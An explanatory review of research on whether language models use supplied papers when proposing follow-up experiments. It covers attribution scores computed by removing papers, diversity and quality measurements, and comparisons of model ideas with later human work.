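# Whether Language Models Can Design Follow-up Experiments from a Body of Literature

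## What it means for a proposed experiment to use the literature

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions and draft documents. Scientists have begun to plan research by giving such models papers and asking which experiments should follow. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two systems of this kind in biomedicine, Co-Scientist and Robin. Co-Scientist proposed existing medicines as possible treatments for a form of leukaemia, and researchers chose which ones to test on cancer cells.

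The *literature set* is the set of papers a model receives to design an experiment from. If there is only one, it is called the *seed paper*. A *follow-up experiment* tests, explains or extends a result that those papers report. Models produce plausible follow-ups in almost any field, but it is hard to know what the papers contributed, because a model trained on a great deal of science could often have made the same suggestion from the topic alone.

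### Two proposals for the same three papers

Three invented papers address whether a language model answers questions about a document more accurately if it first writes out its reasoning. Paper A used one-page medicine leaflets and found that reasoning before answering raised accuracy from 70% to 80%. Paper B used forty-page contracts and found that the same instruction lowered accuracy from 74% to 66%. Paper C counted misquotations in the models' written reasoning instead of measuring accuracy, and found more of them the longer the document was.

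One model reads the set and proposes to test the instruction on more models and datasets, and to add an ablation study. (An *ablation study* removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes.)

Another model starts from the conflict between papers A and B. Their documents differ in both subject and length, and paper C gives a reason to suspect length, since a misquotation in the reasoning can carry over into the answer. The model therefore proposes cutting each of paper B's contracts down to the page that holds the answer, then asking the same questions about the short and full versions, with and without reasoning first. If length is the cause, the eight-point loss from reasoning first on full contracts should shrink or turn into a gain on single pages. If reasoning first still lowers the score by about eight points on single pages, length is not the cause, and legal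 language is a more likely explanation.

"More models and datasets" is a *generic proposal*, meaning it would read much the same without the supplied papers, or with others on the same topic. The contract experiment is a *grounded proposal* because its question, comparison and measurement all depend on specific things the papers report. It would still be grounded if only one of the three did.

The grounded proposal is more useful mainly because each possible result of the contract experiment would support a different conclusion, and the proposal already states those conclusions. If a team instead tries five new datasets and finds that reasoning first helps on three and hurts on two, the disagreement covers more datasets but is no better understood.

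Generic proposals can still be worth running. If paper A tested only one model, testing more is a fair request, and human reviewers routinely make it. But anyone could make it without reading paper A, so it is no evidence that the proposing model used the paper. *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu et al., 2024), a collection of tests of research skills, found the same problem in peer review. It asked the models of the time to find weaknesses in 993 conference submissions, and most of their criticisms were vague enough to fit other papers equally well.

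### Four steps from the papers to a test

To arrive at the contract experiment, a model has to do four things.

1. **Know the field.** It needs to understand what "reasoning first" involves and why an experiment needs a control. The three papers take this for granted.
2. **Find the relevant findings in the supplied papers.** Here the decisive detail is the length of the documents, which the authors may mention only in their methods sections.
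3. **Relate the findings to each other.** A and B conflict, they differ in two respects, and C bears on one of the two.
4. **Turn the open question into a test.** This takes a comparison (short against full contracts), a measurement (the change in accuracy) and a decision rule, which fixes in advance what result would count for or against the explanation.

Three kinds of failure correspond to these steps. *Missing knowledge* means that the model lacks the background it needs to understand the papers or to see which experiment would be informative. *Weak retrieval* means that it has the background but overlooks the finding that the question depends on. *Shallow analysis* covers the last two steps and means that the model has the right findings but lists them without connecting them, or reaches a good question but never designs a test for it. Any of these failures can lead the model to propose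 "test on more models and datasets", so telling them apart takes further experiments.

*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models for this kind of work, gives an example of the third step from distributed learning, where many machines train one model together and some may send corrupted updates. One paper in the set showed that a preparatory step, applied before the updates are combined, can preserve the guarantees against corruption. In another, capping the size of updates ("clipping") helped in practice but had no theory behind it. A third established tighter limits on what any method could achieve. Together, these results raise a question that none of the papers contains: could clipping serve as a preparatory step that preserves the guarantees, if the cap adapted to the share of corrupted machines?

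Chen and colleagues obtained this analysis by having a language model work backwards from the published paper that answered the question. The analysis therefore illustrates the goal but is no evidence that a model could reach it unaided. They write that models simply given a group of related papers tend to produce fluent overviews or "shallow *concept blends*". They also found that training on such reconstructions mostly improved how models relate papers and find a gap, while letting a model look up more text mostly improved the details of its method. This is some reason to think the steps are separate skills.

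For the fourth step, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, start from a real disagreement about answering questions over long documents. One paper credited its gains to a special training method that teaches the model to look up passages first and then reason over them. Another held that giving a capable model more passages is enough. A proposal can describe this disagreement well without helping to resolve it. The group therefore requires every proposal to name the gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest adequate test, the deciding measurement, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis.

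A prompt can list these steps explicitly. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, from March 2026, includes a stepwise prompt that leads a model from gaps in the papers to a question and hypothesis, then a method, and then a way of validating it. Such a prompt ensures that a proposal has the right headings, but the model can still fill in every one of them with generic material.

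### What a model reads and what it remembers

Everything in a proposal comes either from the model's training or from its *context window*, which is all the text the model can refer to while it writes, including its own answer. Anthropic's current Claude models have context windows of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), enough for dozens of full papers, so a literature set now usually fits.

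*Retrieval* means finding the right material. Often a search program picks papers or passages from a large collection and places them in the context window. The model then has to find what matters within the window, and it can overlook a relevant sentence. Retrieval can be weak at either stage. It also depends on how much of each paper the model gets. Abstracts alone might omit that paper B's contracts ran to forty pages, and careful analysis could not make up for that omission.

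A model stores knowledge from training in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's teaching material calls this *parametric memory*. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date when the training text ends. *Memorisation* here means knowledge of a paper from training, which lets a model recall an experiment that it appears to design. If the single-page contract experiment had been published two years ago, a recent model might reproduce it from memory, and the result would look like excellent analysis.

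To limit a model's reliance on memory, researchers choose papers newer than the model. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gave models released in 2025 the titles and abstracts of papers first posted between January and July 2026. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used seed papers from August and September 2026 and supplied their full text and accompanying code. Using newer papers doesn't fully rule out memory, because the concepts in a new paper are often older than the paper.

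### Shared words and shared findings

A proposal can use the papers' vocabulary without using their findings. For example, a further proposal for the invented set might be "Investigate how misquotation affects reasoning-first prompting across medical and legal documents." Every content word in it comes from the papers, but the same proposal could be made if paper A had found a loss and paper B a gain, or if misquotations had become rarer in longer documents.

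Shared words can even make unrelated papers seem connected. *Toward Auto-Research* (2026) gives the example of "mechanism", which refers to a step of a solver in a paper on circuits and to a transformation of image features in a paper on aligning images. Someone who matched papers by similar wording might make a meaningless proposal to carry the mechanism from one paper over to the other.

Automatic scores are easy to inflate in the same way. In one test, Lou and colleagues gave models a published experiment and asked them to explain the reason for running it. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often copied or paraphrased the description of the experiment, which raised their scores on measures of shared wording. Llama 3.1-70B scored 29 on one such measure and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19, but human annotators accepted only 23% of Llama's explanations and 61% of Claude's.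 Both models are now old, but the flaw is in the measure and would make scores for newer models misleading too.

Human authors, too, can cite a paper without building on it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used a model to identify which earlier works shaped a published paper, and told it to leave out those that "share the topic but do not shape the core idea".

### Grounded, new, non-obvious and valuable

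People who call a proposal good may mean that it is grounded, that nobody has done it, that few would have thought of it, or that it is worth the money. American patent law separates the last three by requiring an invention to be new, non-obvious and useful. Each example below, again about the made-up papers, has one of the four properties and lacks the others.

| Property | Meaning | A proposal with this property alone |
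|---|---|---|
| Grounded | It depends on something particular in the papers | Repeat paper B's contract test exactly, after two other teams have done so and got the same 66% |
| New | Nobody has published it | Try reasoning first on questions about theatre programmes |
| Non-obvious | Few researchers in the field would list it | Replace every comma in the documents with a semicolon, which one team has already tried without effect |
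| Valuable | The result would change what people believe or do | Check a hospital's question-answering system on its own leaflets before patients use it, as other hospitals do |

None of the four ensures that an experiment is sound. A reviewer would soon spot a weakness in the contract experiment. Cutting a contract down to the right page shortens the text, but it also removes the need to search for that page. If the loss disappeared, either change might be the reason.

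Real proposals can also have some of these properties without the others. Kanke had six models propose 415 small experiments on seven seed papers. *Model judges*, language models that score or compare proposals, rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but judged only 73 of those to be non-obvious and to go beyond the seed paper as well. The seed papers were only weeks old, and hardly anyone had had time to publish a follow-up, so even an *obvious follow-up*, one that most readers of a paper would list at once, usually counted as new. Such a follow-up may also be useful, and it may depend closely on the paper. These counts rely on model judges, whose preference between two proposals can change when only their order on the page changes, as Wang and colleagues saw in *What Proves You Wrong*.

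When models propose experiments that the original researchers did not run, human experts often judge them unnecessary. Lou and colleagues asked three experts to assess such proposals for 15 papers. The experts judged about 36% of the proposals from OpenAI's o1-preview necessary to support the paper's main claim, and about 22% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Distance from earlier work also counts for little by itself. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals repeated earlier literature less than the human papers did, but they also missed what the researchers went on to do. The difference in repetition was largest in the approach and the research plan, which the researchers reused from earlier work many times more often than the model did. A proposal that nobody took up may still be good. But researchers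 evidently do publishable work with borrowed methods, and a score that rewards distance from the literature would penalize this.

### Why it matters for automated research

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) reports that this system could set its own research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an earlier stage that the company has already reached, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

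Whether an automated researcher uses the literature would matter in practice if it planned its own experiments, because the results of each experiment would become part of the literature for the next. If its proposals would have been the same whatever those results were, it would not be learning from its experiments, however many it ran.

OpenAI adds that such a system could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, but benchmarks or automated tools could measure all ten, and it warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) count steering a whole body of research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human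 judgement is systematically flawed. Without a benchmark to give a poor idea a poor score, a long list of generic robustness checks can seem thorough even if two safety evaluations contradict each other and no experiment on the list would explain why.

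## Removing papers one at a time to see whether the proposal changes

Removing papers is the direct way to test whether a proposal depends on them. Wang and colleagues did this in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (October 2026). Ten open-weight models wrote 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine-learning topics, 7,500 from the topic alone (the *no-literature baseline*) and the rest from sets of eight papers. For part of the collection, the group then removed each paper in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

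### Five ways to choose eight papers

The topics follow the subject areas of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The pool held 24,836 papers. The models received only titles and abstracts. Wang and colleagues used five methods to choose papers for the literature sets, most of them adapted from existing idea-generation systems.

| Strategy | How it fills a set of eight |
|---|---|
| Closest to the topic | Rank papers by how similar they are to the topic, then draw eight at random from the top 100 |
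| Most cited | Rank the topic's 2,000 most relevant papers by citations, then draw eight at random from the top 100 |
| Entities and co-citation | Start from the five papers closest to the topic, add papers that share tasks, methods or datasets with them and papers that others cite alongside them, then draw eight that are not near-duplicates |
| Core paper | Take one paper and up to seven of its references, and fill any gaps with papers close to the topic |
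| Chain of ideas | Start from two papers and follow references back and citations forward, giving two chains of up to four papers, and fill any gaps as above |

Each strategy supplied ten sets per topic, and each model wrote five ideas from every set. Each idea has a title and four parts: the *motivation* (a problem and why it matters), the *core idea* (the central contribution), the *approach* (how to carry it out), and the *validation plan* (how to evaluate it). The validation plan comes closest to a follow-up experiment. But the models had to propose a research idea, not a test of something the papers report, so a plan may only evaluate the model's own new method.

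### What new papers do to a collection of ideas

For the main comparison, the group used four models from 2025, all older than the papers, with 27 to 32 billion parameters. An embedding program turned each idea into a list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings have similar lists. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of ideas in a group, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. *Within-set diversity* covers the five ideas a model wrote from one literature set. *Across-set diversity* covers all 50 ideas it wrote on a topic under one strategy, where only 100 of the 1,225 pairs come from the same set.

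If the papers made no difference, within-set and across-set diversity would both match the baseline. Within-set diversity was 5.6% to 17.9% lower than the baseline under all five strategies, and across-set diversity was 10.2% to 18.1% higher under four of them. So a model's ideas are more alike when they come from the same eight papers, and changing the papers produces a wider range of ideas than asking again with the same ones.

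The exception was the chain-of-ideas strategy, where across-set diversity stayed 0.8% below the baseline. Its sets were more alike than those of the other strategies, with an average distance between centres of 0.046, compared with 0.066 to 0.115. Ideas tended to be more varied when the sets were further apart (a correlation of 0.50 after controlling for topic and strategy).

This is the study's best evidence that the supplied papers matter, and it doesn't involve the attribution score. It is weaker evidence that the proposals are grounded, because ideas that took only their vocabulary from the same papers would also lie close together. The group also didn't test eight unrelated abstracts, which might have spread the ideas out too. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, likewise found that models' ideas stay close to their starting papers.

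Quality and novelty changed little on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model judge, scored each idea from 1 to 10 on validity, feasibility, significance and clarity. The baseline averaged 5.83, and the five strategies averaged between 5.72 and 5.91. Papers slightly raised the ideas' scores for significance and lowered those for feasibility. Their effect on quality also varied by topic. All five strategies lowered quality in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and raised it in scientific and cognitive applications.

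The quality scores don't reliably show how well a proposal uses the literature, though. On 20 ideas about language processing, they correlated at only 0.307 with the average rating of three doctoral students. The judge's standard prompt for quality contains the research area and the idea but none of the papers, so a proposal gets no credit for settling a conflict between two of them.

### Scoring the influence of one paper

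Wang and colleagues' *attribution score* measures how much the model's predictions for a text change when one supplied paper is removed. The method comes from research on question answering. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes parts of a prompt and measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes one sentence at a time and compares the probabilities of every possible next token at each point in the answer.

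The calculation runs as follows.

1. The model writes an idea with all eight papers in its prompt. From here on, the text of the idea stays fixed.
2. At each token of the idea, the model sees the prompt and the idea up to that point. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. Call this distribution P.
3. One paper comes out of the prompt and nothing else changes. The model assigns probabilities again at the same point, which gives Q.
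4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different P and Q are.
5. The average of these divergences over all the tokens in one part of the idea, such as the validation plan, is the paper's score for that part.
6. Dividing by the total for all eight papers turns the score into a share.

The divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

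The sums run over all possible next tokens. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when no token has a nonzero probability under both.

Suppose a model is writing the contract experiment from the three invented papers and has got as far as "cut each contract down to a single". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only "page" or "clause" can come next. With all the papers in the prompt, "page" has a probability of 0.7 and "clause" 0.3. Without paper B, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The midpoint of the two distributions is 0.55 and 0.45.

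- With all the papers: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.1688 − 0.1216 = 0.0472
- Without paper B: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.55) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) ≈ −0.1274 + 0.1726 = 0.0452

Adding half of each gives about 0.046 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is about 7% of the maximum, even though the model's preferred word has changed.

Most tokens will score much lower. If this part of the idea has ten tokens and the other nine score 0.001 each, paper B's average is 0.0055. If the other papers' averages add up to 0.0045, paper B's share is 55%, and it is the *leading paper* for that part.

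That last division removes the size of the effect. If every average were a hundred times smaller, paper B would still have the largest share, at 55%. So even a generic proposal has a leading paper, and its shares can look just like those of a grounded proposal.

### One or two papers usually lead

For the main attribution results, Wang and colleagues had the models write 20 ideas from each set in five of the topics. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers led all four parts between them. A single paper led all four in 39.5%. If the leading paper for each part were chosen independently and at random, those figures would be about 10% and 0.2%.

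Two ideas from the same set of papers often shared a leading paper for a given part, 38.7% to 43.2% of the time compared with 12.5% by chance. Groups of ideas that drew on more varied sources for their core idea were also more diverse (correlation 0.70), but nobody has yet tested whether forcing a model to vary its sources would make its ideas more diverse.

A proposal can reasonably have one leading paper, since a follow-up to one surprising result may need only the paper that reports it. Naming a single leader also obscures cases where a second paper contributed almost as much. One core idea by Nemotron 3 Nano, about deciding when to stop renting skis and buy them, combined two papers that had 36.73% and 36.63% of the attribution, but only the first counts as the leader.

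The order of the papers is a more serious complication. The group shuffled the same eight papers and measured attribution again. Whichever paper came first received 21.7% to 34.5% of the attribution, depending on the model. An equal share would be 12.5%, and no other position received more than 16.4%. A title and abstract twice as long was also associated with a share 4.6 percentage points higher. A paper's relevance to the topic had no clear independent effect.

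The advantage of being listed first weakens the finding that the same papers keep leading. Every prompt for a set listed the papers in the same order, so this advantage alone would make one paper lead repeatedly. The 12.5% chance level does not account for this.

The strong effect of coming first is surprising, because models of this size have little trouble finding a fact anywhere in a prompt. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model varied by only 2.3 percentage points in English. But a request for a research idea, unlike a question, doesn't tell the model what to look for, so the model may settle on the first workable starting point it finds, which would be a form of weak retrieval.

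The effect may also come partly from the measurement. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trace models' advantage for early text partly to *attention sinks*, tokens near the start that draw a lot of the model's attention whatever they contain. So deleting the first paper could change the model's predictions more than deleting the fifth, even if the idea used neither. Shuffling the papers can't separate these explanations.

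### Do people and the models themselves name the same papers?

In question answering, researchers can check an attribution method against the sentence that contains the answer. An idea has no such sentence, so Wang and colleagues compared the attribution scores with two other opinions. Human annotators ranked the papers by their connection to each part of an idea. Their ratings had a modest correlation of 0.454 with the attribution scores, but the annotators agreed even less with one another, at 0.360. Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have weighed a paper's roles differently, since one paper can motivate a problem while another supplies the method.

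After the models wrote an idea, the group also asked them which papers they had used. The models named the highest-scoring paper for 77.6% of the parts. Some of that agreement could arise because a model tends to name the same few papers every time, so the group compared each idea's scores with the model's report for another idea from the same eight papers. The match fell to 53.0%. The difference of about 25 points suggests that the score reflects something about the particular idea.

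However, a model's own report isn't a reliable record of what influenced it. A model can produce an answer from memory and then attach a source that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citations that support a statement from citations the model relied on in making it. In the paper's experiment, the model had not relied on up to 57% of the sources it cited.

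In one case where the attribution scores disagreed with GLM-4's own report of which papers it used, the scores look more believable. GLM-4 proposed using "Indra representations" to align a model's outputs across text and images. One of the eight papers it was given introduces that method and received 82.7% of the attribution for the approach. GLM-4 instead named three papers on image generation and visual reasoning, which together received 10.3%.

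### Newer models, reasoning and closed models

The group gave the same literature sets to the 2026 successors of the four models. With the 2025 models, papers had raised diversity above the baseline by an average of 0.015 over the five strategies, but with the 2026 models they lowered it by 0.015. Almost all of the change came from the baseline, which rose by 0.027 as the newer models produced more varied ideas from the topic alone. Diversity with papers stayed about the same, and there is no sign that the newer models had begun to ignore the papers.

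Quality, by contrast, fell by 0.34 points without papers and by only 0.09 with them, so papers went from lowering the average score by 0.17 to raising it by 0.08. Most of this shift in the papers' effect came from the Qwen and GLM families, and the effect hardly changed for Gemma. The cause is hard to identify, because successive models differ in both training and design, and the 2026 models may have been trained on some of the papers.

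Reasoning before answering improved individual ideas but did not make the collection more diverse. The average quality of the 2026 models' ideas rose from 5.71 to 6.04 with reasoning on, but ideas from the same eight papers were still 17.1% to 24.5% less diverse than the baseline. Changing the papers raised diversity only 2.5% to 5.9% above the baseline under four strategies, and the chain of ideas fell 6.6% below it.

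With reasoning, the ideas also scored higher for novelty relative to the eight supplied papers, at 3.37 out of 5 compared with 3.16 without it. But when ideas on two topics were compared with papers from a web search, the novelty score fell from 2.29 to 2.21. The comparison with and without reasoning covers diversity and ratings but not attribution, so it doesn't show whether reasoning led the models to combine more of the papers.

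Attribution needs the full list of next-token probabilities, which wasn't available for three closed models, so the group measured only diversity, quality and novelty for them. All three are the lighter models in their families.

| Model | Diversity without papers | Within one set | Across sets, entities and co-citation | Across sets, other four strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.273 | 0.215–0.230 | 0.224 | 0.308–0.342 |
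| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.314 | 0.226–0.261 | 0.237 | 0.359–0.400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.347 | 0.266–0.280 | 0.281 | 0.332–0.378 |

Proposals were again less diverse within one set of papers than across sets, and the difference was mostly larger than in the 2025 open models. Under the entities and co-citation strategy, however, changing the papers made almost no difference. For all three models, diversity was at most 0.002 higher across sets than within one set, as would happen if the models had received nearly the same eight papers every time. Wang and colleagues do not explain this, and the strategy behaved like the others with the open models, so those three figures are best set aside.

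Luna and Flash-Lite got their highest quality scores with no papers, and Haiku did slightly better with a core paper and its references.

### What a high attribution score leaves open

The attribution procedure never generates a new proposal. It keeps the model's original text and measures how much the probability of those tokens changes when a given paper is removed. The score doesn't show what the model would have proposed without that paper, which might have been the same experiment in other words. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that such scores have no definite meaning until the analyst states what stays fixed, and points out that letting the model write a new text answers a different question from rescoring the old one. The diversity results do involve new texts, but they show the effect of a whole set of papers, not of one paper.

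Holding the text fixed also hides any influence a paper has through earlier sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the source of the birth year affects the first sentence but may leave the second almost untouched, because the model can still calculate the age from the first. The validation plan is especially prone to this problem because it comes last in an idea. Paper C might be the reason the motivation names document length as a possible cause, but once length is mentioned there, deleting paper C will barely affect the plan to vary it.

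Walker and Ewetz (2025) address this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* by also tracing influence through the model's earlier output. On small Llama and Qwen models, their method gave more faithful attributions than methods that link each token directly to the prompt.

A paper can influence a proposal because the model misread it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that this kind of attribution credits such a paper anyway. If a model took paper B's eight-point loss for a gain and built an experiment on the mistake, paper B would still score highly.

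One of the ideas that Wang and colleagues print in full has a less obvious flaw. Gemma 4 received eight abstracts. The first two were for LangFlow, a language model that produces text by gradually refining noise, and TraceRouter, a method for cutting the internal pathways that carry harmful content. Gemma 4 proposed applying TraceRouter to models like LangFlow. TraceRouter received 67.6% of the attribution for the core idea, and LangFlow received 65.5% for the validation plan. The proposal is grounded because it borrows a specific method from one of the papers.

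Its validation plan would compare the altered model with an unaltered one and with a different type of diffusion model, measuring harmful content and perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. According to the plan, success would show that the method preserves language ability better than fine-tuning (further training) or simple shifts of the embeddings. But the comparison includes neither of these alternatives, so no result could show that. Much of the plan's high attribution may come from its use of perplexity, which LangFlow's abstract reports but most researchers would measure anyway.

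The models also had little to analyse, since abstracts often omit details such as the length of paper B's contracts. The small average effect on quality is therefore weak evidence of what the same models would do with full papers.

The last problem matters most for the contract experiment, which came from relating papers to each other. Suppose a proposal depends on a conflict between papers A and B. Deleting either paper removes the conflict, so deleting A, deleting B and deleting both might each score 0.04. If the proposal instead depends on a finding that both papers report, deleting one leaves the finding in the prompt and might score only 0.002, while deleting both might score 0.04. Removing papers one at a time would then make the finding look almost unused.

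This kind of repetition is common enough to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents that state the same fact in more than one place. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered the marked location but not when they covered every copy. Nobody has measured this for research ideas, but overlap seems likely in sets made of a core paper and its references. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in teams of AI agents. The paper assigns one member a contribution of 3.0, but removing members one at a time gives that member zero.

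The standard remedy is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages a paper's effect over every combination of the other papers. *MaxShapley* (2025) applies it to AI search answers, whose sources also overlap and complement one another. With eight papers, this means scoring 256 combinations. Deleting papers in pairs would take only 28 further runs per idea and would reveal both conflicts between two papers and findings that two papers share.

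## Comparing model ideas with the follow-up work that researchers did

Model ideas can be compared with the work that researchers published after reading the same papers. The largest comparison of this kind is Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. Its July 2026 revision covers 219,655 ideas, up from 37,802 in the first version.

### Five papers in, one idea out

Tang and Yang grouped papers into research areas by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two papers as related if they cite the same earlier work. References that almost everyone cites count for less. This gave 155 areas in 12 fields, from sociology to mathematics. For the years 2020 to 2025, they drew 11,520 starting sets, each with one paper and four others from the same area that were published no later than the first.

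Five systems turned the titles and abstracts of each set into an idea. The simplest made a single request to a model. The other four, including a reconstruction of Co-Scientist, added steps such as searching the literature, criticising drafts and ranking candidates. Four open-weight models ran on every set, and GPT-5.4 ran on a sample from 2022.

A model then rewrote every idea and every human paper in the same format to reduce the effect of differences in writing style. Tang and Yang computed four measures from keywords and from embeddings of each text's research question and method.

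- *Breadth* is the average distance between pairs of ideas in one area. The comparison is with pairs of human papers in that area.
- *Exploration distance* is how far an idea lies from the centre of its five starting papers. The comparison is with later human papers that cite at least one of the five.
- *Frontier alignment* is the share of the field's most common keywords in the following year that a group of ideas covers.
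- *Potential impact* is the average citation score of the 20 human papers nearest to an idea, none of them newer than the starting set. Zero is the average for the area and year.

| Measure | Ideas minus human papers, averaged over 12 fields | Range across fields |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | −0.030 | −0.047 to +0.008 |
| Exploration distance | −0.064 | −0.088 to −0.037 |
| Frontier alignment | −0.080 | −0.141 to −0.039 |
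| Potential impact | −0.073 | −0.161 to −0.006 |

The ideas score lower on all four measures, except in mathematics, where they do not score lower on breadth. The breadth gap is small. The average distance from the centre of an area, a related measure, was 0.340 for the ideas and 0.362 for the human papers, a difference of 6%. Some narrowing is also expected because a handful of models worked from 20 starting sets per area and year, while the human papers came from many teams who had read different things.

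The instructions explain part of the gap in exploration distance between model ideas and human papers. Under the single-request prompt, a model's idea must be "grounded in the literature above", meaning all five papers, while a human paper counts as follow-on work if it cites just one of them, perhaps in passing. Systems that could search for more literature moved further from the starting papers, but their alignment and impact improved little.

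Frontier alignment is hard to interpret as a measure of foresight. Llama-3.1-8B, the oldest and smallest model, came closest to the human papers, covering 36.3% of the keywords to their 39.1%. Gemma 4 31B covered only 25.9%. The human follow-ups also appeared later than anything the models received, so the researchers had more time to pick up new vocabulary. However, the models may have known some of the later papers from training, which would make the true gap larger.

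The impact result is the weakest of the four. Tang and Yang report averages of 0.387 for the ideas and 0.492 for the human follow-ups, a gap of 21.3%. But 0.387 is lower than the average for any of the five systems (0.411 to 0.427), and the breakdowns by system and by field both imply a gap of about 0.073, or 15%. In the main text, they also score human papers by their own citations, but an idea has no citations, so they give it the average of its neighbours. Among human papers, the correlation between that average and a paper's own score is only 0.155. GPT-5.4's ideas had no impact gap (0.472 compared with 0.464 for the human papers), although they were more alike than any other model's.

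### New methods for the same questions

Tang and Yang also had a model check whether each idea's research question and method already appeared in the five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, but 90.4% had a new method. When three models repeated the check, all three agreed on about three quarters of the labels. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

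One starting set of five papers dealt with how a model can learn from links that are far apart in a graph, which is a network of linked items. Gemma 4 produced an idea from these papers in each of the five systems: PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. Most of these ideas combine random walks through the graph, polynomial functions and simple message passing between neighbours, in different arrangements.

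One of the five papers reports that classic graph networks are strong baselines. If so, the gains of the newer methods might shrink against a classic network tuned with equal care. A direct follow-up experiment would test this, but none of the one-sentence summaries of the five ideas proposes it. The full proposals may include such a comparison, but it isn't the focus of any of them.

### Bridging and combining

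*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* examines this habit more closely, using 11,683 papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal Nature Communications. For each paper, nine models received the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that had shaped it (usually six or seven), and each model proposed an idea.

GPT-5.4-mini labelled every human and model idea by *opportunity* and *method*. The opportunity is the reason the idea is worth pursuing, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or separate lines of work that someone could connect (a *bridge*). The method is the kind of contribution, such as a proof, a measurement or a *synthesis* of existing approaches. There are seven possible labels for each. On 150 papers, the model's labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

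The models' ideas were more often bridges (47.1% to 64.2%, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas) or syntheses (22.5% to 38.7%, compared with 5.1%). When a model rewrote a sample of the ideas as single sentences, it used "integrate" or a similar verb for 34.2% of the model ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. Human ideas more often replaced one component of a method (9.13%, compared with 0.92% of the model ideas) or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had confounded.

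The prompt's instruction to "synthesize the research gap" might have encouraged bridges. With more neutral wording, the number of bridges fell somewhat for Qwen3-8B (from 5,807 ideas to 5,247) and rose for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 6,094 to 6,368). Reasoning before answering made both models bridge more, with Qwen3-8B going from 49.7% to 71.1%.

A bridge can be specific. Bridges made up 58.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's machine-learning ideas, but its ideas scored slightly better than the human papers for naming a precise bottleneck and avoiding boilerplate.

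The comparison is also less even than it looks. The human ideas come from thousands of teams, and any single researcher's ideas might be as narrow as one model's. The human ideas also come from finished papers, and a team may have started with a bridge but ended up replacing one component after some experiments failed. Both differences would widen the gap, but neither easily explains one this large.

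### Full-paper summaries instead of abstracts

Models might bridge because abstracts give them little else to work with. To test this, the group had Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each earlier paper in 1,000 of the inputs in full and summarise its motivation, method and insight. The group then replaced the abstracts with these summaries.

| Opportunity | Qwen3-8B, abstracts | Qwen3-8B, summaries | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, abstracts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summaries |
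|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge between separate lines of work | 456 | 551 | 489 | 521 |
| Missing explanation | 353 | 284 | 281 | 246 |
| Failure or risk | 85 | 69 | 94 | 95 |
| Missing evidence or measurement | 43 | 41 | 58 | 55 |
| Cost, data or other resources | 38 | 29 | 18 | 20 |
| Assumptions that are too narrow | 17 | 21 | 21 | 27 |
| Puzzle or contradiction | 8 | 5 | 39 | 36 |

More material did not reduce bridging. Bridging clearly increased for Qwen3-8B, but the increase for DeepSeek is small enough that it could be chance. This suggests that short abstracts are not the whole problem, at least for these two fairly small models.

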